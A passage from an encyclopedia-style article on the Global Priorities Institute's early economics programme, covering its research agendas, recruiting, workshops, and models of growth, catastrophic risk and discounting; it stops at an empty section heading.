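# The Global Priorities Institute's economics research, 2018–2019

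## The institute and its first economists

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how someone with limited resources can do the most good. It opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Philosophers founded the institute, which was based in the Faculty of Philosophy. Hilary Greaves, its first director, wrote the first research agenda with William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher and an early figure in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to help others as much as possible. The agenda came out in December 2017. That month, 80,000 Hours (2017), a career advice organisation, broadcast an interview with Michelle Hutchinson about setting up the institute. The host explained that the hope was to guide money and talent to where they would have the most impact.

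Economics was meant to make up half of GPI. In the first two years its share was much smaller, and GPI put a good deal of effort into increasing it.

### The question and its vocabulary

*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) defined *global priorities research* as research on the issues that arise in asking how to use limited resources to do the most good. *Cause prioritisation* is the part that compares whole problems. It is harder than choosing between two ways of relieving blindness, whose benefits can be measured in the same units. In an earlier agenda with the same title, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) listed the answers then most common among effective altruists, which were global health and development, farm animal welfare and the reduction of existential risks, and asked whether these were the right ones.

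Greaves and MacAskill assumed that prioritisation of every kind should be based on *expected value*. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, the same as a project certain to save ten. But GPI treated their assumption as open to challenge, and in 2018 one of its working groups studied whether tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs should determine what people do.

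*Longtermism*, in the 2019 wording, is the view that today's actions differ in value mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. The 2017 wording referred to the value of actions rather than to differences in it. This small change was useful because a vast future gives no reason to choose between options that leave it equally good. The view assumes that all the consequences of an action count, including indirect ones, and that a given harm or benefit matters equally whenever and wherever it happens. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists thought that longtermism made reducing such risks the best use of money, an inference that GPI listed as something to check.

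GPI wanted economists partly because a question about scarce resources is an economic question. It also hoped to found an academic field whose results policymakers and intergovernmental bodies would use, and those bodies take much of their advice from economists. Greaves and colleagues complained that mainstream economics and policy research typically treats the far future as something nobody can improve directly, so that promoting growth is the best one can do for it. Disputing this would require models of growth and of discounting (giving later costs and benefits less weight), preferably published in economics journals.

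### From the first agenda to the second

The agenda of December 2017 had eighteen headings in three groups. The first group was cause prioritisation. The second, "cross-cutting considerations", included whether to give now or later and how donors with different values should coordinate. The third was the scope of effective altruism, meaning how far, if at all, individuals, companies and governments ought to pursue it. One heading, "altruistic economics", covered how economic theory would change if each person's utility function were the utilitarian one. Economists usually either assume self-interest or assume little about what people value. Two philosophers wrote the agenda, and they included plenty of economics but did not sort the projects by discipline.

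They had also written it to serve the effective altruism movement. GPI's stated mission at that point was to develop the movement's intellectual roots and win acceptance for its core tenets throughout academia. By February 2019 the mission had become "world-class, foundational academic research on how most effectively to do good", which an economist with no interest in the movement could endorse much more easily.

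Two economists, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Philip Trammell, joined Greaves and MacAskill in writing the second agenda. They reduced the three groups to two sections of eight headings each, one on longtermism and one on general issues in prioritisation. They put animal welfare and the scope question in an appendix of topics that GPI was not working on, for reasons of capacity and focus. Discounting and economic indices for longtermists each got their own heading. When a reader asked online whether the order of the headings reflected GPI's priorities, GPI replied that it loosely did, subject to keeping similar subjects together.

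The labels were probably the document's most useful feature for recruiting, because an economist could see at once which problems GPI hoped to hand over. The authors marked each research project PHIL, ECON or both, and gave the subfield. The question of whether to discount future welfare merely for being later has both labels. A question about indirect effects in medical ethics has only PHIL. The question of whether longtermism makes existential risk the highest priority has only an ECON label (growth, catastrophic risk and macroeconomic theory), though one might have expected it to be left to philosophers.

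### The "new economics team"

The Global Priorities Institute promised this second agenda in a November 2018 update, saying that it was drafting the document with its "new economics team". A year later, its annual report for 2018–19 described its post-PhD research team as "currently comprised entirely of philosophers". The makeup of the economics team explains the apparent contradiction.

Trammell did not have a PhD. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows*, a list of the graduate students the foundation supported in 2019, describes Trammell as an Oxford graduate student in economics who was working with GPI and had a first degree in economics and mathematics from Brown University.

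O'Keeffe-O'Donovan received a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and was GPI's Assistant Director for economics from 2018 to 2022, but also held a postdoctoral research fellowship in economics at Nuffield College, Oxford, from 2017 to 2021. GPI seems to have treated the Assistant Director role as management and left the research post to Nuffield. If so, its economics team in 2018 consisted of one economist with a doctorate, who helped run the institute, and one student.

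Both economists were at work by the autumn of 2018. MacAskill, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Mogensen (2018) presented the institute's goals in *Global Priorities Institute*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London on 27 October. The November update lists ten papers in progress, of which only O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's study of water pumps in Tanzania was conventional economics. Trammell's paper was about an infinite regress in decision theory. Economics had a larger share of the topics in GPI's working groups, where researchers brainstormed a subject from the agenda and then ranked the articles they might write on it. Two of the seven subjects for 2018 were plainly economic: long-run growth when new technology is dangerous, and coordination among donors.

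GPI briefly explained the imbalance in its November update, saying that building up economics had been "more challenging due to GPI being founded by philosophers". This is surely part of the reason. Academics hire through people they know, and Greaves and MacAskill had noted in 2017 that some of the best philosophers were taking an interest in effective altruism, while most other academics had never heard of it. But the founders' background does not explain why the gap lasted after GPI decided to close it.

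### Looking for people to hire

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) advertised for several economists to start in autumn 2019, on four-year contracts as postdoctoral or senior research fellows, with the aim of publishing in top economics journals. GPI's annual report, posted on 24 December 2019, still showed no economist on the post-PhD research team. A later advertisement, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, offered senior fellowships in partnership with the Department of Economics. Fellows would earn £41,526 to £49,553 a year and have at least half of their time for GPI's topics.

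A lack of money does not seem to be the reason. By the time of the annual report, GPI had received £2.5m from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and £3m from other private donors. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* (2020), Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,298,715 in April 2020, which GPI intended to spend on additional early-career fellows in philosophy or economics.

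The more likely reason is that there were few suitable people. When the Global Priorities Institute announced a new programme for young economists in 2019, it said that effective altruism had produced many enthusiastic people with undergraduate training in economics, but that few senior economists yet appeared to engage directly with the foundations of prioritisation. The Forethought list supports the first point, since ten of its fourteen fellows were graduate students in economics or a closely related field, at places such as Harvard, Stanford and MIT. If senior economists were scarce and junior ones plentiful, it made sense to spend on the junior ones and wait, and most of what GPI did in these two years is consistent with that approach.

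### Scholarships, prizes and fellowships

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) named its economics awards after Tony Atkinson, an economist of inequality who had spent the end of his career at Oxford, and the matching philosophy awards after Derek Parfit. The Atkinson Scholarship funded a doctorate (DPhil) in economics at Oxford. Under the published terms, GPI covered fees and at least £19,000 a year in living costs for the first two years, and the Department of Economics covered the remaining one to three. Applicants needed a dissertation topic relevant to global priorities research, and the selectors also considered what each person might contribute to the field over a whole career. GPI could take at most two new scholars a year across both subjects.

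GPI awarded the Atkinson Scholarship from 2019 to 2023, so it had no Atkinson Scholars in its first year. It is unclear who held the scholarship in 2019. Michael Wulfsohn and John Mazlich appear as Atkinson Scholars in a staff list from the institute's last years. Wulfsohn spoke at a GPI workshop in July 2019, but so did many people who had no post there. Trammell also held the scholarship at some point before mid-2022.

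*The Sir Tony Atkinson Memorial Prize*, from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), offered students already at Oxford £5,000 a year for up to nine terms and a term at GPI working on a research project of their own. According to GPI's *Memorial Prize Winners announced*, the first winner in economics was Itzhak Rasooly, a doctoral student with a project on mathematical ethics. Tomi Francis won the prize in philosophy.

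The summer programme, which GPI first ran in 2018, brought doctoral students and other early-career researchers to Oxford to try a project from GPI's agenda, often one unrelated to their earlier work. By November 2018 GPI had filled every place for philosophers in the 2019 programme but still had places for economists. Fourteen people came in 2019, each for up to about eight weeks. They each worked with a GPI researcher, and the programme ended with a conference and a prize for the best write-up. Ten academics who were more senior also visited over the year, mostly in the same summer months.

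The predoctoral fellowship was GPI's only scheme exclusively for economists. A predoctoral fellow works as a researcher for a year or two before starting a doctorate, which has become a common route into the best economics graduate schools. GPI expected to take about two fellows in the first round, in 2019. They would assist senior researchers at GPI and in the Department of Economics, and could take a graduate course. In its announcement, GPI discouraged people who planned a career in mainstream development economics or domestic policy analysis, and tentatively recommended microeconomic theory, political economy, discounting and optimal timing, and catastrophic risk. GPI argued that theory would probably be more valuable than empirical work for the time being, because so little data bears directly on effects over very long timescales.

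A second hiring round closed in January 2020. According to the job description, *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, the fellows were to report to O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and divide their time about equally between assisting a member of faculty, doing their own research on the agenda, and helping to plan GPI's research, for example by checking whether a topic deserved a paper. Pay was £29,176 to £34,804. Longlisted candidates had to spend twenty minutes answering questions on video about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research, so the movement still had a larger role at GPI than the new mission statement might suggest.

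### Lectures and workshops

GPI also wanted some contact with economists who were already professors, since students take years to reach that position. In 2018 it set up the Atkinson Memorial Lecture with Oxford's Department of Economics. According to the department's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2019* (2019), the purpose was to encourage academic economists to research "topics related to global prioritisation".

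Yew-Kwang Ng, a welfare economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave the first lecture on 22 February 2018. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018), Ng accepted that poverty still mattered immensely, but thought that rising incomes in countries like China and India had made it less pressing, and proposed two other priorities. One was to lower the chance of human extinction, because even a small change in the probability of so large a loss is worth a great deal. The other was to reduce animal suffering, because people could greatly reduce it at little cost to themselves, or even at a saving. GPI followed Ng only on extinction, and its new agenda a year later placed animal welfare in the appendix. Marc Fleurbaey of Princeton gave the second lecture, on valuing far-future generations, on 11 June 2019.

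After the lecture, Fleurbaey stayed for GPI's workshop on the economics of catastrophe, which began the next morning. It was one of four two-day workshops that GPI held in 2019, and the only one wholly about economics. The other three were the first in a numbered series and took place on 18–19 March, 1–2 July and 12–13 December, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research*.

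All of these meetings mixed ordinary academic papers with much shorter talks. GPI let people speak for ten minutes, or even three, about ideas at a very early stage. This suited an institute trying to attract newcomers, since an economist who had never worked on extinction was unlikely to have a finished paper on it but could give a ten-minute talk. The March meeting, on longtermism, was by invitation and set aside 45 minutes for "speed pitches" for future projects, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI workshop on longtermism*. Short talks made up most of the June meeting. The Global Priorities Institute's *Workshop on the Economics of Catastrophe* lists fourteen short comments, most of them in ten-minute slots, followed by lightning talks on where economics could and could not help and a closing roundtable on what further work economists should do.

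GPI organised the July workshop with the Forethought Foundation, whose fellows filled much of an afternoon of parallel sessions. The second day of the December workshop was about predicting and influencing the far future. Gustav Alexandrie, Jonas Kurle and Benjamin Tereick are on the programme, the Global Priorities Institute's *3rd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, but it gives no affiliations, and speaking there did not imply a job at GPI. Tereick became a postdoctoral fellow at GPI, but must have started later, because none of its postdocs in December was an economist. Alexandrie became a predoctoral fellow, very probably also later. There is no good evidence that Kurle was on the staff at the time either.

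### What the recruiting led to

Economists with doctorates eventually took up research posts at GPI. Loren Fryxell's *Academic Profile*, for instance, lists a 2020 PhD from Northwestern University and a postdoctoral position at GPI, so Fryxell arrived after the founding years. Of the two original economists, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan left in 2022 for GPI's largest named funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*, the move was first to lead research on cause prioritisation, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan now directs the funder's technical AI safety programme. Trammell stayed on as a research affiliate and took a postdoctoral post at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab while finishing the Oxford doctorate.

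The workshops may have done as much as the job advertisements to connect economists with GPI. Antony Millner spoke at one in March 2019 and Dean Spears at one in December, and both appear as research affiliates in the list of publications that GPI put out when it closed. Affiliates, whose main jobs were elsewhere, wrote most of the listed papers that appeared in the most prestigious economics journals, including those in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. GPI never really solved the problem of employing senior economists, but a fair number were willing to be associated with it.

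The predoctoral fellowships produced the clearest results. GPI's closing page lists fourteen placements for former fellows: two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics, and one each at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan School of Management, Oxford, the Toulouse School of Economics and Zurich. The programme aimed to place fellows in graduate schools of this kind. It is too early to tell whether they will go on to do global priorities research, since even those from the first round would only recently have finished a doctorate.

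The summer programme had merged with Forethought's fellowship by 2023 and, like the institute, has ended, but the workshops have continued. The sixteenth met in Oxford on 23–24 June 2026, nearly a year after the institute closed. Its organisers invited people to hear talks on philosophical questions (PhilEvents, *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, 2026).

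## Economic growth and catastrophic risk

Governments usually treat economic growth as good for future generations as well as for people alive today. In their 2019 agenda, Greaves and colleagues asked whether this still holds if growth also brings new dangers. Growth could improve the whole course of the future, so its benefits may be very large. But much of it comes from new technology, which may raise existential risk, for example through nuclear accidents, engineered pandemics or artificial superintelligence. Growth can also worsen climate change and increase meat consumption. They asked how far these drawbacks make growth a poor proxy for long-run welfare, and whether the two are even positively correlated. They wanted economists to adapt growth models to weigh the benefits of growth against the risk of catastrophe, and to look for an index that tracks long-run welfare better than GDP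 per person.

A Global Priorities Institute working group had already discussed the problem in 2018, including how fast one country should grow if its growth imposes risks on others. A country keeps most of the income from its own growth, while everyone shares the risk of an engineered pandemic. A government that cares only about its own citizens will therefore tend to accept too much risk.

### An illustration

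The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the world's annual utility is 5 units today, rises by 0.02 a year for 200 years and then stays at 9. Extinction counts as zero, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. If we weight each year's utility by the chance that humanity is still there to enjoy it, the whole future is worth

∫ e^(−0.001t) u(t) dt ≈ 8,625 units.

Suppose a policy moves all growth forward by one year. Utility is then 0.02 higher in each of the next 200 years and no different after that, because it reaches 9 either way. Humanity can expect to survive for about 181 of those 200 years, so the gain is 0.02 × 181, or about 3.6 units. Cutting the chance of immediate extinction by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.001 × 8,625, or about 8.6 units. The faster growth is therefore not worth it if it raises the risk of immediate extinction by more than 3.6 ÷ 8,625, or about 0.042 percentage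 points.

The limit depends partly on the ceiling on utility. Without the ceiling, if utility rose by 0.02 a year for ever, the limit would be 0.08 points. The hazard rate has a larger effect. At 0.01% a year, there is much more future to lose, and the limit falls to about 0.004 points. At 1% a year, it rises to about 0.26 points. The example also gives later welfare full weight and assumes that the hazard rate stays the same however rich people become. Much of the later research is about that last assumption.

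The same numbers illustrate the problem between countries. If only one country, with a tenth of the world's utility, grows faster, its citizens gain a tenth as much and have a tenth as much to lose, so their limit is still 0.042 points. The limit for the world as a whole is 0.0042 points, because everyone bears the risk, so the country would accept ten times as much risk as it should.

At a workshop in July 2019, MacAskill added improving civilisation's trajectory, if it survives, as a third option alongside faster growth and lower extinction risk. He asked how the cost-effectiveness of all three compares (Global Priorities Institute, *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, 2019). In the illustration, raising the final level of utility by 1%, from 9 to 9.09, would add about 74 units, since the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. That is far more than a year's growth is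 worth, but the improvement may also be far harder to achieve.

### Two starting points in economics

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *Life and Growth* (2016) how growth theory changes when technologies can save lives or cost them. The answer depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about η%. With the usual utility function, the value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption c, is

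ū·c^(η−1) − 1/(η−1),

where ū is a constant that reflects how good it is to be alive. If η is above 1, this multiple rises with income. For example, let η be 1.5, and take someone who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000, or four times as much. If consumption quadruples to $80,000, the value of a year of life rises to $800,000, or ten times as much. Richer people have less use for another purchase and more reason to want to stay alive.

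Jones found that a society with such preferences should move resources from consumption to safety, and that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below what is feasible. But most of the paper is about individual deaths. In Jones's fuller model, mortality depends only on spending to save lives, so higher consumption creates no danger.

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot decide which to prevent by running a separate cost-benefit test on each. Suppose that η is 2, that people would permanently give up 25% of their consumption to avert any one catastrophe, and that averting it costs 15%. Each project passes the test on its own, but under Martin and Pindyck's rule society should avert three such catastrophes and not a fourth. Paying for three leaves people with 61% of their original consumption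 and paying for four leaves 52%, and each further 15% cut reduces their welfare by more than the one before.

This effect comes from the size of the costs. A foundation spending a few million dollars does not make the world noticeably poorer, so the result matters more to governments than to most donors. Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021) later included deaths, converting them into an equivalent loss of consumption. In both papers, the fraction of income people will pay for protection does not depend on how rich they are, so growth does not make them more careful, unlike in Jones's model.

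### The workshop on the economics of catastrophe

In June 2019 the Global Priorities Institute brought together economists who worked on catastrophes, philosophers, and specialists in particular risks. The aim was to share existing research, find open questions that economics could answer and that mattered for prioritisation, and start work on some of them. The economists included Marc Fleurbaey, Geir Asheim, Stéphane Zuber and Ilan Noy. The philosopher John Broome spoke on how to think about the badness of extinction, and other talks covered biotechnology and AI. Niel Bowerman concluded that climate change is very unlikely to make the Earth uninhabitable, but that nobody can rule this out entirely.

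Economists' standard tools are not well suited to these subjects. Nicolas Treich of the Toulouse School of Economics had made this point a month earlier at the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Guest Seminar* (2019). Standard methods ignore whether people's risks of dying are correlated, so they treat a 1% chance that a thousand people all die together the same as a thousand separate 1% risks.

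Aurélie Méjean and R. Daniel Bressler both presented models of climate change. Economists usually treat climate policy as a transfer from people today to richer people later, which implies that someone who strongly dislikes inequality between generations should want to postpone the cost. Méjean and co-authors added a small risk that warming leads to extinction. In their model, strict policy was best for people with low aversion to inequality, as usual, but also for people with high aversion. People with high aversion especially dislike an outcome in which few people ever live and those few are relatively poor, and weak climate policy makes that outcome more likely.

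Méjean, Pottier, Fleurbaey and Zuber were more cautious in a related article, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020). Low aversion to inequality and a preference for large populations favoured the most ambitious policy, and higher aversion had the opposite of its usual effect only in some cases. Opposed ethical views seem to agree in fewer cases than the talk suggested.

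Bressler criticised climate-economy models for either leaving out deaths from warming or counting them as lost output. Bressler added mortality and population to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model. In the July version of the talk, this tripled the estimated welfare cost of climate change. In the published article, *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), Bressler estimated the social cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 at $258, compared with $37 without the deaths. The best policy changed from gradual cuts to full decarbonisation by 2050. Bressler also suggested using the method for pandemics and nuclear war, since existing models handle large changes in population poorly.

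GPI planned to publish a short article listing the workshop's main research questions. In its annual report that December, GPI mentioned the workshop but no article, and it is unclear whether one ever appeared. The workshop may have been more useful as a source of the paper that became GPI's main answer to the growth question. Lennart Stern gave a ten-minute talk there on reducing extinction risk in a growth model, and Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner later thanked Stern, Bressler and Michael Wiebe for suggesting the paper's idea.

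### "Existential Risk and Growth"

Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, wrote the first draft of *Existential risk and growth* in the summer of 2019. In a forum post that September, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner said the work was part of a summer research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, also at Oxford. There is no good evidence that it belonged to GPI's own summer programme. Its connection to GPI was Trammell, who supervised it. GPI then issued a version as a working paper (Aschenbrenner 2020).

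The September draft, by Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, builds on Jones but makes consumption itself dangerous. The hazard rate h is

h = k · C^ε / H^β,

where k is a constant, C is the world's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls or locks that prevent accidental nuclear launches. The exponents ε and β give the strength of each effect. Totals matter here because the climate responds to all emissions together, not to emissions per person. With ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard rate by about 7%.

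Humanity's chance of long-run survival is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time. If the hazard rate stays constant, X is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, however small the yearly risk. Humanity has a chance of surviving only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite.

If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even when the share of resources going to safety never changes. If ε is somewhat larger than β, a fixed share leads to disaster, but society will raise the share as it gets richer. If η is above 1, it will do so quickly enough to have a chance of surviving. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, a pattern Aschenbrenner called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. If ε is much larger than β, safety research cannot keep up and disaster is inevitable.

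Aschenbrenner thought the world was probably on the Kuznets curve, but the evidence was limited. The danger seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably grown too, which suggests that ε is larger than β. There were no good data on safety spending, and Aschenbrenner conceded that the hopeless case was "surprisingly possible".

Aschenbrenner simulated the Kuznets curve with a hazard rate of 0.1% today, and raised population growth, which drives economic growth in this model, from 1% to 2% for thirty years. The hazard rate rose and stayed higher for hundreds of years. But people became rich and moved resources to safety sooner, so the chance of long-run survival rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. The gain depended on making the economy permanently larger. A boom followed by an equal slump reduced the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage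 points.

Some readers of the forum post doubted that this should change anyone's mind about growth. One pointed out that in the simulation, faster growth only increases the risk over the next hundred years, which might be the period that matters for AI. Another worried about the assumption that the world spends the right amount on safety given how impatient people are, because rival states might do much worse. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged in the draft that actual spending was unlikely to be optimal, but defended the optimum as a rough guide to what institutions would aim for. That leaves unanswered the working group's question about countries that endanger each other.

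Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, starting with a simpler argument that needs no assumptions about policy. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, humanity must pass through every dangerous level to reach the safer ones, and moving faster means spending less time at each. If no safe level lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed. In either case, faster progress does not reduce the chance of survival.

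They then added policy with a new hazard function,

h = k · A^a · x^b.

A is the level of technology, which grows at a fixed rate, and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society enjoys. Society gives up the rest for safety. They assumed that b is larger than both a and 1. Under this assumption, the risk would fall if people held their consumption constant and put every further gain into safety. The assumption also rules out the hopeless case of the 2019 draft, in which the speed of growth makes no difference. With η above 1, the hazard rate again rises and then falls, and survival is possible.

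In the new simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The chance of survival was 19.3% in the old simulation. The increase comes from the figures the authors chose, not from evidence that the world is safer. Both simulations start from a hazard rate of about 0.1% today, but risk starts falling after about 25 years in the new one and keeps rising for much longer in the old one.

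The conclusion can fail in at least two ways. First, the danger may come from developing new technologies rather than from having them. In the "Russian roulette" model in Jones's 2016 paper, for example, each new discovery might be fatal. Making the same discoveries sooner then leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping would avoid the risk from later ones. Second, the result applies to technology as a whole. If safety measures improve on their own timetable, speeding up everything else can reduce the chance of survival to zero. A race to build powerful AI could plausibly fit either case, so the paper is a weak argument for speeding up AI in particular.

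In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) were more guarded. They found that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Faster growth increases both consumption and safety up to that rate, but beyond it society has to choose between them.

Others have since applied this approach to advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, let risk rise much more slowly with consumption and still arrived at sharp warnings about extinction. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is about how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. GPI's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) still listed the effect of growth on catastrophic risk as an open question.

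### Is preventing extinction special?

All of this work treats survival as the main thing at stake in the long run. Two pairs of researchers questioned how much follows from that.

At a Global Priorities Institute workshop in December 2019, Dean Spears presented "Arguments for short-termism", written with Mark Budolfson. They accepted the ethical premises of longtermism but thought people should mostly concentrate on the next few hundred years. Later generations will extend, ignore or reverse whatever this one starts, so the best thing to leave them may be the ability to make good decisions. Spears and Budolfson therefore recommended investing in children's early health and skills, which helps the children themselves and makes the next decision-makers healthier, smarter and more productive.

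This is a good argument against elaborate plans for the distant future. It is less persuasive against work to prevent extinction, because extinction could happen within the few hundred years that Spears and Budolfson had in mind, and no later generation could reverse it. More productive people would also develop new technology faster, including dangerous technology, so the case for investing in children depends partly on how economic growth affects catastrophic risk.

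Gustav Alexandrie spoke at the same workshop about the long-term value of saving lives. Saving someone today can change the size of the population long afterwards, and Alexandrie suggested that with little discounting this effect might be worth more than the immediate benefit. Alexandrie and Maya Eden developed the idea in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They found that in standard population models, other interventions also have lasting benefits, which can be large enough to make these interventions at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk.

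Suppose, for example, population grows at a fixed rate with no upper limit. Preventing the deaths of 0.1% of the world's people then makes every later generation 0.1% larger. In expectation, this adds as many future people as cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. This equivalence holds only if the population never makes up the loss. After many past disasters, survivors had more land and resources each, and the population recovered. If population tends to return to the same level, saving lives has little effect on how many people live later, and preventing extinction regains its advantage.

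## Discounting and when to give

The growth calculations above gave later welfare full weight. Economists who assess public policies usually give it less, and at the discount rates many of them use, almost nothing that happens more than a century or two from now affects the result. In the 2019 agenda, Greaves and colleagues separated the question of how to compare benefits that arrive at different dates from the question of when a donor should spend, given that money can earn a return in the meantime. The two are easy to confuse because both involve interest rates, but a donor who cares equally about every generation may still do more good by waiting.

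### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a project will give people an extra £1m to consume in 100 years. They will probably be richer than people today, so the money will do less for them. If consumption grows at a rate g, it will be e^(gt) times as high after t years. With η again measuring how quickly extra consumption loses its value, an extra pound at that point will add e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as an extra pound today. If g is 2% and η is 1.5, people in 100 years will consume about 7.4 times as much as people today, and an extra pound will add about 5% as much welfare.

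Policymakers may also give welfare less weight only because it comes later. This is pure time preference, and at a rate δ it multiplies the weight on welfare by e^(−δt). The product of the two factors is e^(−(δ+ηg)t), which amounts to discounting consumption at the rate

r = δ + ηg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. If δ is 1%, r is 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%, and the £1m counts as about £18,300 today. If δ is zero, r falls to 3% and the £1m counts as about £49,800.

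Someone can therefore discount consumption at 3% a year and still care equally about every generation. The distinction matters most for benefits other than money. If a project will prevent a year of severe pain a century from now, income growth is no reason to discount that benefit. It counts in full if δ is zero, and about 37% as much if δ is 1%. Greaves and colleagues likewise thought that donors should discount extra consumption according to the recipients' wealth, but that discounting reductions in existential risk needs some other basis.

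Small differences in r have very large effects over a century. In the 2019 Atkinson Lecture, *Valuing (far) future generations*, Fleurbaey (2019) compared four rates from the debate about climate policy. Applied to the £1m, they give these values:

| Discount rate | Who favoured it | Value today of £1m in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Nicholas Stern | £223,000 |
| 3% | The Obama administration | £49,800 |
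| 4.5% | William Nordhaus | £11,100 |
| 7% | The first Trump administration | £900 |

Fleurbaey also ran Nordhaus's climate model with a policy of reaching zero emissions by 2030. Without discounting, the benefits looked enormous beside the costs, but at a 7% discount rate, only the costs were visible on the graph.

### Should later welfare count for less?

Much of the disagreement between Nordhaus and Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, was about δ. Nordhaus set it at 1.5%. Stern rejected pure time preference and used 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out. Nordhaus defended a higher discount rate by appealing to market interest rates, which reflect people's actual preferences. But Fleurbaey pointed out that people mostly save and borrow for their own purposes, such as retirement, so their choices reveal little about what they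 think they owe to people several centuries from now.

Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero. Ramsey himself called discounting future enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) takes that phrase as its starting point. John Rawls agreed with Ramsey, despite being a leading critic of utilitarianism. The basic reason, as the philosopher Simon Caney stated it, is that being born later does not make a person less deserving or their needs less pressing.

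Stern thought that only one ethical argument for a positive δ had any force, that people may be partial to the generations closest to them. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019), Mogensen examined this argument much more carefully than philosophers had before. Most people think it is permissible to care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps a little less about their grandchildren than about their children. Each later generation is more distantly related to people today, so its welfare may count for less. Caney's reason does not rule this out, because someone can care more about their wife than about other people without thinking that other people have a lower moral status.

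Derek Parfit had dismissed the idea in about a page. He objected that family ties make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen found this hard to believe, because diverting a runaway trolley onto your own child seems much worse than diverting it onto a stranger. Parfit's other objection was that kinship cannot support a constant δ. Kinship adds to the concern people owe everyone, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today, and δ must fall towards zero.

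Mogensen accepted that, with a falling δ, one generation may make plans that the next will want to reverse without having learned anything new. Economists usually treat such reversals as irrational, but Mogensen thought they would be a fault only in a single person, since later generations are different people with different loyalties.

The comparison with strangers tightly limits how much discounting kinship can justify. At a constant 1.5% a year, one person's welfare today counts as much as that of 1,710 people in 500 years. Anyone who accepts that weight on grounds of kinship must also put a benefit to one relative ahead of the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considered excessive. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, Mogensen suggested that the weight on future people's welfare should never fall below 1/500. With δ at 1%, as in the example, it would reach that floor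 after about 620 years.

The far future remains important if each future person counts for at least 1/500 as much as a person alive today. If 10 billion people live in each century for the next million years, 100 trillion people will live in that time. Even at 1/500 each, they count as much as 200 billion people today, or 25 times the current population. Partiality may justify some discounting, but it does little to weaken the case for longtermism, and Mogensen accepted that people today might have to make very great sacrifices.

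Kinship gives a British donor no reason to prefer clinics in Bangladesh now to flood defences there in a century, because the donor is usually unrelated to either group of beneficiaries. People also have different descendants, so there seems to be no single δ for a government to use. Mogensen answered both difficulties by considering what the whole current generation should do together. Suppose that two mothers can jointly save two of three drowning people: each mother's child and a stranger. Together they have most reason to save the two children, although neither mother alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. All future people are descendants of the current generation as a whole, so if that generation can have shared reasons of this kind, one rate can apply to them all.

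This works only if humanity as a group can have such reasons, a question Mogensen left open. It also does not remove the floor. Humanity as a whole happens to have no living strangers, but finding people on another planet should not change how much anyone's descendants matter. Mogensen also thought that morality requires only a little of this partiality and permits the rest, so a donor who wants to be impartial can mostly ignore it.

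Beard and Kaczmarek rely less on family ties to defend pure time preference in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They also appeal to equality and to the fact that future people may never exist.

### Extinction and poor futures

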